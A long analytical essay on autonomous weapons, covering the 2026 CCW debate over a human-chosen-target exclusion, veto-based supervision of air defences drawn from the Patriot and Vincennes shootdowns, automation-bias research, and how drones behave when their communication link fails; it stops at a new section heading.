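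The chair's reading doesn't quite match Norway's. Suppose the operator of the example drone approves three trucks on three different roads, and the link fails before the drone attacks any of them. On Norway's reading, the drone is an autonomous weapon when it goes after them, because the trucks do not form one group in space and time. On the chair's reading, an owner could argue that the operator determined the grouping by choosing those three. The chair's reading seems more sensible here, since a person chose each truck, but it also gives makers a reason to load long lists of approved targets before take-off.

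### When a choice goes stale

The case of the three trucks is still easy to judge if the drone attacks within a minute. Suppose instead that the operator approves an attack on one truck, the link drops, and the drone loses track of the truck behind a hill. An hour later, it finds the same truck parked outside a clinic. The operator chose the truck without knowing about the clinic.

Brazil raised this problem on the first day, and Ireland took it up. The Irish delegate argued that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's assessment of the target "degrades over time". A weapon could therefore fall outside the description because of an assessment that was no longer valid. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should also refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair responded by adding "and the moment of engagement", so that a weapon would fall outside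 the description only if people had determined both the target and the moment.

On 1 September, Israel asked the chair to delete that phrase. Israel argued that the essential question was who determines the target, and that if a person has chosen the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". This is persuasive for a missile that flies for four and a half minutes, but less so for a drone that may search for an hour, because the target's surroundings can change completely in that time.

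Other states tried to loosen the wording. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Norway, Canada, Denmark and South Africa supported, and the United States suggested "timing of attack", which Japan preferred. Singapore objected to the verb "determine". Its delegate pointed out that nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do, and that a state can only settle the circumstances it expects. Singapore proposed that personnel should determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea agreed. Singapore was right about the verb, but its alternative would require little, since almost any competent planner already takes expected circumstances into account.

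China objected that armies have, since the First World War, had weapons set off by something other than the operator, who cannot know the exact moment in advance. A condition about the moment would therefore bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. If China meant mines, they are a poor example, because whoever lays a mine has not chosen a specific target and so could not use the exclusion anyway. China wanted the phrase removed, but was willing to say that the moment "may also be taken into account", depending on the operational context.

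Belgium, by contrast, worried that mentioning the moment or circumstances would exclude autonomous weapons from the description whenever a human had fixed that moment or those circumstances in advance. But adding a second condition to an exclusion makes it harder to satisfy, so mentioning them would have kept more weapons in the description.

The chair explained "specific group of targets" at length in the understanding he recorded on 4 September, but did not mention timing or circumstances. Taken by itself, that omission favours Israel's view. The dispute does not affect the drone in approval mode, where the shot follows the choice within seconds, but it matters a good deal after the link is lost.

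| What the drone does | On the chair's statement of 4 September | If the moment or circumstances also counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at a truck as soon as the operator approves it | Outside | Outside |
| Picks a truck in veto mode, and the operator does not object | Inside | Inside |
| Loses its link and attacks a vehicle that matches its profile | Inside | Inside |
| Loses its link and attacks a convoy the operator had picked | Outside | Depends on the delay and what has changed |
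| Loses its link and finds an approved truck an hour later | Outside | Probably inside |

The veto-mode row assumes that letting a shot go ahead is different from determining the target. When an operator watches the screen and does nothing, the drone has still chosen the target. A government might argue that the operator has accepted the drone's choice as their own, but if not intervening were enough, almost no supervised weapon would count as autonomous.

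### Reading capability and use together

The paragraph now contains a capability test with an exclusion based on use. The main clause applies according to what the drone can do, which does not change from one attack to the next, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack.

One way to reconcile the rules is to look at when each applies. Officials review and test a weapon before anybody has planned an attack with it. No personnel are choosing a target at that stage, so the exclusion cannot apply, and the drone is covered because of its lost-link mode. When an operator later approves a truck as a target and the drone fires, that attack is excluded. If the drone hunts for targets by itself the same afternoon, it is covered again. This is workable because the drone's makers cannot avoid scrutiny of its riskiest mode, and its crew does not have to treat every approved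 shot as an autonomous attack.

A government could instead argue that its operators always choose the target, so its drones are never autonomous weapons and no rule written for such weapons applies to them. New Zealand seems to have anticipated this argument. It asked that the exclusion be understood narrowly, so as not to imply that "such systems or uses are exempt from otherwise relevant safeguards".

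Late changes to the rest of the report make the broader loophole more attractive. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, the stages when developers can still remove a lost-link mode, after Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes. The report still covers legal reviews, in paragraph 37 according to Türkiye's closing statement.

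### Human judgement and the off switch

A weapon is not unlawful just because it fits the description. Pakistan stressed that the paragraph "does not by itself prohibit anything". Other paragraphs set out the consequences, and those on human judgement and control matter most for a weapon that only sometimes acts alone.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, including limits on which types of target the weapon can attack autonomously, and where, for how long and how many times. These limits all suit a fallback mode because someone can set them before take-off. The operator of the example drone has already marked out an area, and could also limit it to one attack and ten minutes of searching.

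Another measure was that states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The drone's radio off switch does not work during jamming, but because of the "and/or", a timer that ended the search would satisfy the measure without any link. A maker could also argue that the radio switch alone is enough, since the draft did not specify whether deactivation must remain possible after the link has failed. Nigeria still counted timely deactivation among the draft's safeguards on 31 August, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the late cuts.

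The December draft would also have stopped a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. The drone changes its behaviour when the link fails, but if the operator enabled the fallback before take-off, the switch to lost-link mode is arguably one of those parameters and not a change to them. Türkiye put a similar reading on record on 4 September. It said paragraph 36D allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", but did not mention searching for new targets.

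Türkiye was worried about lost links all week. On the first morning it warned against rules that would hamper systems that need "limited autonomy to complete their mission or defend themselves" when jammed or when communications are poor. It also wanted the chair to restore a statement, missing from his August suggestions, that human control does not imply constant direct control. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

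The group did not adopt Türkiye's interpretation, but it fits the measures in the December draft, none of which requires a person to watch the weapon throughout. A limit on how many attacks a weapon can make by itself would be pointless if a person had to direct every one. The interpretation leaves open how much control is enough when the drone is searching for targets out of contact with its operator.

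The ICRC wanted firmer limits on what such a weapon may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, a restriction that earlier drafts had included. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. An operator with a working link might notice the change, but a drone searching for a stored vehicle shape would not detect it.

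The July draft also required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, a requirement the ICRC considered essential to meaningful control. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report mentions neither predictability nor reliability. This omission matters especially for a rarely used mode, because crews have little experience of how it behaves.

### The November Review Conference

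The experts recommended that the convention's parties endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to discuss would not settle the remaining issues, and wanted negotiations on a protocol. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them parties to the convention.

At the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, the parties agreed to "develop" an agreement because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The new mandate lasts two years and doesn't settle whether the agreement will be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the UN's disarmament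 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility is "still open", as Anews reported.

Paragraph 25 also allows later changes to the description of autonomous weapons, including adding or removing certain types of system. Italy had suggested leaving any such exclusions to the next stage. A government that does not want a drone's lost-link mode to make it count as an autonomous weapon can therefore still ask for an exception. If the new group also works by consensus, any other party can block it.

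## How much control does a supervisor with a veto have?

The best evidence about vetoes comes from air defence, where since around 1980 crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves. Their experience suggests that a veto gives people some control over whether a weapon goes on firing, but much less over whether any one shot is right. Shortage of time is only part of the reason. In two of the best-documented accidents, the crew had a minute or more to decide and still destroyed a friendly or civilian aircraft.

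### How a supervised weapon fires

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, describes how an engagement usually unfolds. A radar picks up an object, and a computer works out its speed and path. The computer compares these with the engagement zones loaded into it, which take account of the known routes of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send the object a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. If several objects look threatening, the computer ranks them by rules that people programmed earlier. Then the gun or launcher fires.

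Switching from manual to automatic mode moves the human from being in the loop to being on it, so the crew and its commanders make most of their decisions before anything appears on the radar. They choose the mode, the sector of sky to cover and the kinds of flight path that count as an attack. After that, the operator can hold fire and can abort some interceptor missiles in flight, but can't recall shells once they have been fired.

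The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, is a warship's last defence against missiles. Its criteria for choosing targets can be narrow because few harmless objects fly at a ship the way an anti-ship missile does. Armies also use it on land as a counter-rocket gun, to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Aegis is a much larger system that connects a warship's long-range radar to its weapons and can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. It can run automatically in some circumstances, but it also gives officers the information they need to make their own decisions.

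The Patriot, a land-based missile system operated by 18 countries (CSIS, *Patriot*), began as a defence against aircraft and later gained the ability to stop ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an unusually close account of its automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers had told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A mistaken shot mattered little for Safeguard, because it would fire only in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where a mistaken shot could hit a friendly jet or an airliner.

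Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement short of stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. They switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each engagement.

### The veto window

A supervisor can have very little time to use a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that a radar first detects an incoming missile 25 kilometres away, and that the defenders must stop it before it gets within 2 kilometres. The missile would cover the 23 kilometres between those points in about 77 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 23 seconds at 1,000 metres a second.

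The supervisor doesn't get all of that time, because the system first has to establish a reliable track. If this takes 15 seconds, 62 seconds remain for the slower missile and 8 for the faster one. If eight missiles arrive together and one person considers them in turn, that person has an eighth of the remaining time for each.

| Illustrative time available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
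|---|---|---|
| From first detection to the last point for stopping it | 77 seconds | 23 seconds |
| After 15 seconds of tracking | 62 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Per missile, if eight arrive together | about 8 seconds | 1 second |

The supervisor has even less time than these figures, because the interceptor also needs time to fly. If it averages 1,000 metres a second, it takes 2 seconds to reach a missile 2 kilometres away, which leaves the supervisor 6 seconds instead of 8. A supervisor could save time by judging all eight missiles as a group. That makes sense if they come from the same direction at the same speed, but a friendly aircraft mistakenly included in the group would not be assessed separately.

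Real systems may leave the supervisor less time because they don't wait until the last moment to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that five short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, take around six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. For the Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, the estimate is 9 to 10 seconds. Crews have good reason to let a weapon fire early because a miss at long range leaves time for another shot. But if a gun opens fire after six seconds, its supervisor has only those six seconds to veto the shot, however far away the missile still is.

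The study argues that at such speeds even a requirement for human approval becomes a veto with a time limit, because the operator can do little more than accept or reject the machine's choice. But if the operator freezes or looks away, a weapon in automatic mode still fires, while one in manual mode does not.

The need for speed is a much weaker justification for a short veto window on the example drone, because in veto mode it attacks vehicles on the ground, and usually nothing is flying towards the operator. The drone's makers choose the delay before it fires, and they could choose two minutes instead of five seconds. With the longer delay, the drone would sometimes lose a target that drove away.

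### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) coming directly towards the battery.

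The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. It also did not answer the IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using.

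The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they complied with the rules for self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also had little information of their own to check the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture.

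The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was firing by itself. According to the ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley blames both shootdowns on reliance on automatic mode. If the ministry is right, the crew had more than a veto, since the missile would not have launched unless they decided to fire, and they still acted on the computer's mistake.

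After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before anything fired. Crews left their Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked onto the F-18.

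In principle, the standby arrangement gave people firm control, because no missile could launch without a human act. But that act was the order to return the launchers to ready, and the director gave it without knowing, or without remembering, that it would cause an attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Hawley also doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

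The same system did very well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriots had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But in those 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The 60 or so Patriot units deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low rate of error per observation was enough to cause a disaster.

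The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. An Army briefing went further and recommended running the systems manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley is less hopeful about relying on operators, because people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods when nothing happens. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

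American policy already required "positive human control" over such systems. Hawley says that nobody clearly defined it and that in practice it could mean little more than someone sitting at the console. After the 1991 war the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. It later added exercises based on the 2003 accidents and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

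### The USS Vincennes

The Patriot crews trusted their computers too much, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes misread accurate data. On 3 July 1988 this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, rather than the ship's Aegis system, decided to attack. He gave the order while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

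The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five to decide. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) concluded that the sensors had collected accurate data. The plane was climbing, but a crew member began to report that it was losing altitude, and three others believed the same. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

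By then the crew had identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. Their equipment had picked up a military IFF code, but it may have come from a different aircraft. An operator had set the query to cover the area around the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow a departing plane. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 identification.

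The official investigation could not satisfactorily explain the altitude mistake, but *Meaning-less Human Control* offers a likely reason. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane descending. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the contact was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

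Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, because so much else pointed to an attack and so little time was left. Crowe had at first told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, but then accurate data could not have saved the airliner once the crew had decided what it was.

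According to Crowe's review, Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. The crew misread measurements rather than overruling a verdict from Aegis. The remedy for that is a clearer display, and Crowe recommended one that would show directly whether a contact was climbing or descending. The official record therefore does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The paper presents this as an example of algorithm aversion, which means dismissing a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

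### What experiments have found

Psychologists call the pattern in the Patriot cases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers usually distinguish errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they act on its wrong advice. The two are hard to separate for a supervisor with a veto, who can accept the machine's wrong decision by doing nothing.

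Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, because checking a machine that is nearly always right seems like wasted effort. Making a supervised weapon more accurate can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

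People are also slow to take over from automation. Hawley summarises considerable evidence that operators who have been out of the loop take longer to notice that something is wrong, and then longer to work out what is happening and respond. Over months they can lose the skill to do the job by hand, a known problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Simulators are of limited help, because the extreme situations in which a supervisor has to step in are the hardest to reproduce in training.

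Most experiments on automation bias have been small, and few have involved military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger one, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

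People changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those advised by the AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI and greater knowledge correcting that overconfidence. People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify.

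These results are weaker evidence about supervisors than they might seem. Changing an answer is a sign of bias only if the advice was wrong or the person had good reason to doubt it, and the headline rates combine good and bad advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so it would have been sensible for many of them to take advice from almost any source. Very few had a strong background in AI, so the 16% figure is less certain than the rest of the curve.

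In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely. This is some evidence that military education helps, but the researchers caution that they cannot prove it was the cause. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and just under half of those invited completed the survey. The members of the public had taken it at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with AI chatbots.

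Participants in both studies also made their own decisions before they saw any advice. A supervisor in automatic mode usually sees the machine's choice first and has to find a reason to disagree. An experiment that imitated a veto would show participants the machine's decision first, run a countdown and treat silence as consent.

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the fear of being hit or the exhaustion of a long watch. Wrong advice was also common in these experiments, while a good air defence system might give its crew one false alarm in a career, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people are less careful when wrong advice is rare. But real crews know their equipment and work in teams, so they may catch mistakes that someone answering an on-screen survey would miss. Teams can also spread a mistake, as happened on the Vincennes. Accident inquiries do not provide the missing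 evidence, because they investigate shootdowns and so leave out the cases where a crew correctly vetoed one.

### How much does the supervisor add?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a combined human and machine system does. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Call the machine's classification Y and the final outcome, attack or no attack, Z. The human share is then

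$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the machine's decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The human share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, because knowing the machine's decision then removes all the uncertainty, and 1 if the outcome is independent of that decision.

Douer and Meyer apply this to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and lets a human decide whether to attack. They assume that the human is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has separate information, such as a camera view where the machine uses radar. The result depends mainly on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. The human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the human,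 and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. The share falls because a rational operator defers to a machine that is much better at the task.

When the operator and the machine are equally good, the operator's share is roughly 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor. The share can also rise when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. If the machine is three times better than its operator, a large disagreement raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who is far more worried than the designers about hitting civilians will therefore have more influence, even if the operator is no better at identifying targets.

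The model gives the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because it ignores time. This omission is serious for air defence, where the weapon may fire before the supervisor has decided whether to stop it. Douer and Meyer also let their operator attack objects that the machine has rejected, which a supervisor with only a veto cannot do. Their figures are therefore probably too high for most supervisors of automatic weapons.

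The measure also counts an operator's influence whether or not it improves decisions. Someone who ignored the machine and flipped a coin for each target would score 100%. The measure is still useful for showing when an operator has little real influence, and it explains why the Tornado case went so badly. The Patriot crew had almost no information that the computer lacked, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it. An upgrade to the Crotale, a French air defence system, suggests a better arrangement. According to its manufacturer, as quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control*, an infrared camera lets the operator see whether an object on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

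### Why most vetoes could be mistakes

When errors are rare, even an attentive supervisor may stop many more right engagements than wrong ones. Suppose that 1 engagement in 1,000 is wrong, and that the supervisor stops half of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Over 100,000 engagements, the supervisor stops 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 right ones. About 1 in 40 of those 2,048 vetoes is correct.

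By Douer and Meyer's measure, this supervisor's share of the influence would be about 7% if the machine classified half of all objects as targets. Nearly all of that influence would come from stopping shots that should have gone ahead.

A supervisor who learned this from experience would soon stop using the veto. Most would never learn it, though, because someone who oversees 20 engagements has only a 2% chance of encountering even one that the machine gets wrong.

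Whether 40 mistaken vetoes are worth one correct veto depends on how much harm each mistake does. A mortar shell that gets past a counter-rocket gun may land in an empty field, but a missile that gets past a ship's defenses may sink the ship. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes disaster, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet, and the captain had decided not to engage it. The Navy then gave commanders in the Gulf more freedom to fire first, and Rogers was acting under those looser rules. It is hard to ask crews to veto freely after a failure to shoot has killed people.

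The result is very different if errors are common. By Hawley's count, 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft. At that error rate, about 85% of the same imaginary supervisor's vetoes would have been correct. A sceptical crew would have been very valuable that spring, but the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. Nobody on duty could have known the true rate, because it depended on how many friendly aircraft were in the area and whether their IFF was working.

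### The case for supervised weapons

The veto is only one of several limits on what a supervised weapon can hit, so people who defend these weapons do not have to claim that it catches most errors. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted much of this argument. In 2020 it said that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. They operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them.

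*Meaning-less Human Control*, which quotes this statement, replies that limits on where and what a weapon attacks should not make up for an operator who has almost no role in the particular decision to attack. This describes the operator's role fairly, but it doesn't show that the weapon is dangerous. A gun that fires only at small objects falling steeply towards a base has very little opportunity to kill the wrong person. The crew control such a gun mostly by choosing where to put it and what it should shoot at, and a supervisor who never uses the veto may be doing nothing wrong.

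The defence gets weaker as the weapon's range grows and aircraft come within it, because restricting a weapon to missile targets protects people only as well as the weapon can tell a missile from an aircraft. The Patriot system that hit the Tornado had classified the aircraft as a missile, and so as an object with nobody inside.

Narrow sectors and safe corridors can help because they do not depend on anyone's judgement in the last minute. The Tornado was following published procedures for returning to base, and the inquiry found that it might have taken a different route if planners had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and range. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, and the Army briefing suggested marking safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance.

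Training is a slower remedy. Hawley considers highly automated air defence necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because a supervisor who interfered too much would make things worse. But crews have to accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it. They also need long practice with difficult cases, not drills they can pass by repeating a procedure. The cadet experiment modestly supports the idea that training can improve people's judgement about machines, though it did not test Patriot operators.

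Supervisors can also shut a weapon down after its first error. This helps most when the error comes from a lasting fault. If a computer classifies every aircraft on a certain approach as a missile, stopping the weapon after one shot may save all the aircraft that follow. A shutdown helps much less with random errors, because one error doesn't make the next shot more likely to be wrong. Somebody also has to notice the error, find its cause and choose a fix that works.

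In 2003, the standby arrangement that commanders introduced after the loss of the Tornado did not prevent the loss of the F-18. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers specifically approved the shot. Patriots launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more came.

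Most of these arguments are less convincing for the example drone. It hunts vehicles, which usually have people in them, and a civilian truck can look much like a military one. A wrong attack might not be obvious from the air, so the operator might not know there was an error to respond to. But the drone's makers have more freedom than the designers of a ship's gun. They can lengthen the delay before it fires and give the operator a source of information that the targeting software does not use, such as reports from people on the ground.

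## What should a weapon do when its communication link fails, and which answers make it autonomous?

A supervisor cannot veto an attack once the link to the weapon fails. The weapon then does whatever its makers and crew arranged beforehand. It may fly home, crash itself on purpose, finish an attack that a person ordered, or look for something else to attack. Its response makes it autonomous only if it can select a target that no person has chosen. In the Ukraine war, most drones that attack through jamming seem to steer towards something a pilot picked, but at least two models may select targets themselves.

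### How a link fails, and how the weapon notices

The enemy causes only some lost links. Hills block radio signals, and so does the curve of the Earth when a drone flies low and far away. Equipment also fails. In February 2009 an electrical fault cut off all communication with an American Predator drone near Balad in Iraq, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). Friendly forces can also interfere with each other's signals. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes a Reaper, a larger armed drone, that was rolling down a runway in Kuwait when another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency. The first aircraft lost its link, left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

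In war, the most common worry is jamming. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes jammers in Ukraine that broadcast electronic noise on the frequencies carrying a drone's flight commands and video. Crews also go silent on purpose, because an enemy can locate a transmitter. When the silence is planned, the people involved know beforehand when contact will end.

A link can also fail in only one direction. In May 2009 a Predator lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, and never came back to base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). An operator in that position might still be able to send commands but could not see the aircraft's sensor data, so approving a shot would be little better than guessing.

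A drone usually detects a lost link by checking for a short signal that the control station sends at regular intervals. If none arrives for a set time, the drone starts its fallback mode. At 30 metres a second, a drone that waits 2 seconds travels 60 metres before the fallback begins, and one that waits 30 seconds travels 900 metres. But if the wait is very short, a hill that briefly blocks the signal could trigger the fallback.

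Losing the signal does not reveal whether a drone is behind a hill, being jammed, or cut off from a control station that no longer exists. Sometimes people can't determine the cause even after an investigation. When a Predator disappeared in 2017, U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that it had lost its link "for unknown reasons", and they finished without finding the wreckage.

### Seven possible responses

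The table lists the main responses, from those that involve no target to the one that leaves most of the choice to the machine. The last column classifies each response under the standard view of autonomous weapons.

| Response to a lost link | What people have settled beforehand | Does this response make the weapon autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Return or land | Where to go | No |
| Loiter and wait for the link | Where to wait and for how long | No |
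| Self-destruct or disarm | When to give up | No |
| Continue to a target already chosen | The particular target | No |
| Reacquire that target after losing track of it | The particular target, but not which object the software will take for it | Depends on how the software recognises it |
| Attack another target in a preset group | Every member of the group, or only a description | Depends on which |
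| Search an area for anything that matches a profile | The area and the profile | Yes |

A drone that returns, waits or destroys itself selects no target, but these responses can still go wrong. To return, a drone has to know where it is, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation as well as the radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can update its position by recognising landmarks such as crossroads. It can then go home or fly on through the jammed area until satellite navigation works again. A drone that waits needs a second fallback for when its fuel or battery runs out.

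When the Predator near Balad could no longer accept commands, it began a pre-programmed routine that shut down its engine. The crash destroyed the aircraft, which was worth about $4.5 million, but hurt no one.

Seven months later, on 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It did not return, and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) stated only that a crewed American aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reported that, after repeated attempts to regain control, an F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the Reaper's engine before it could reach Tajikistan. According to the article, the controller then regained the link at the last minute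 and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

For a while, nobody controlled an armed Reaper that was heading for another country. Neither account suggests that it could pick a target by itself, so the incident did not involve an autonomous weapon. The link later came back, which is a good reason for a weapon to delay anything irreversible.

### Where human selection ends

A weapon that loses its link and continues to a target people chose can look autonomous to an observer. The Bumblebee is a small attack quadcopter made by Perennial Autonomy, which was founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The New York Times watched a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and a navigator, Bober, use one against a warehouse where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones sent there. After Lipa and Bober compared the camera image with a map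 and agreed on the building, Lipa flipped a switch that let the software fly the attack. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall.

The lost link didn't change who selected the target. The Bumblebee wasn't in a fallback mode, because Lipa had handed over control while the link still worked. It attacked much as a homing missile does. The 2012 American rule on lost links also depended on whether an operator had already selected the target.

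Sari's article for the Lieber Institute calls the step that matters "individuation", which means confirming that a particular object is the one to attack. A crew can do this before launch if it knows the specific object, but if it knows only the kind of object, it has to leave individuation to the machine, however carefully it has described the kind. As Sari points out, deciding that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets doesn't establish whether the thing a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

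The same test applies to preset groups of targets. Suppose the example drone's operator loads the positions of three particular bunkers before take-off and tells it to attack the second if smoke hides the first. A person has picked out each bunker, and the software only changes the order. If the group is "air-defence radars in this valley", the software picks out each radar. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a newer version of the Harpy, the Harpy NG, that follows pre-programmed rules for ranking radars and moves on to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones. With the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that Sari discusses, the user sets the policy on secondary targets, so two air forces could give the same bomb different fallbacks.

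### Finding the same truck again

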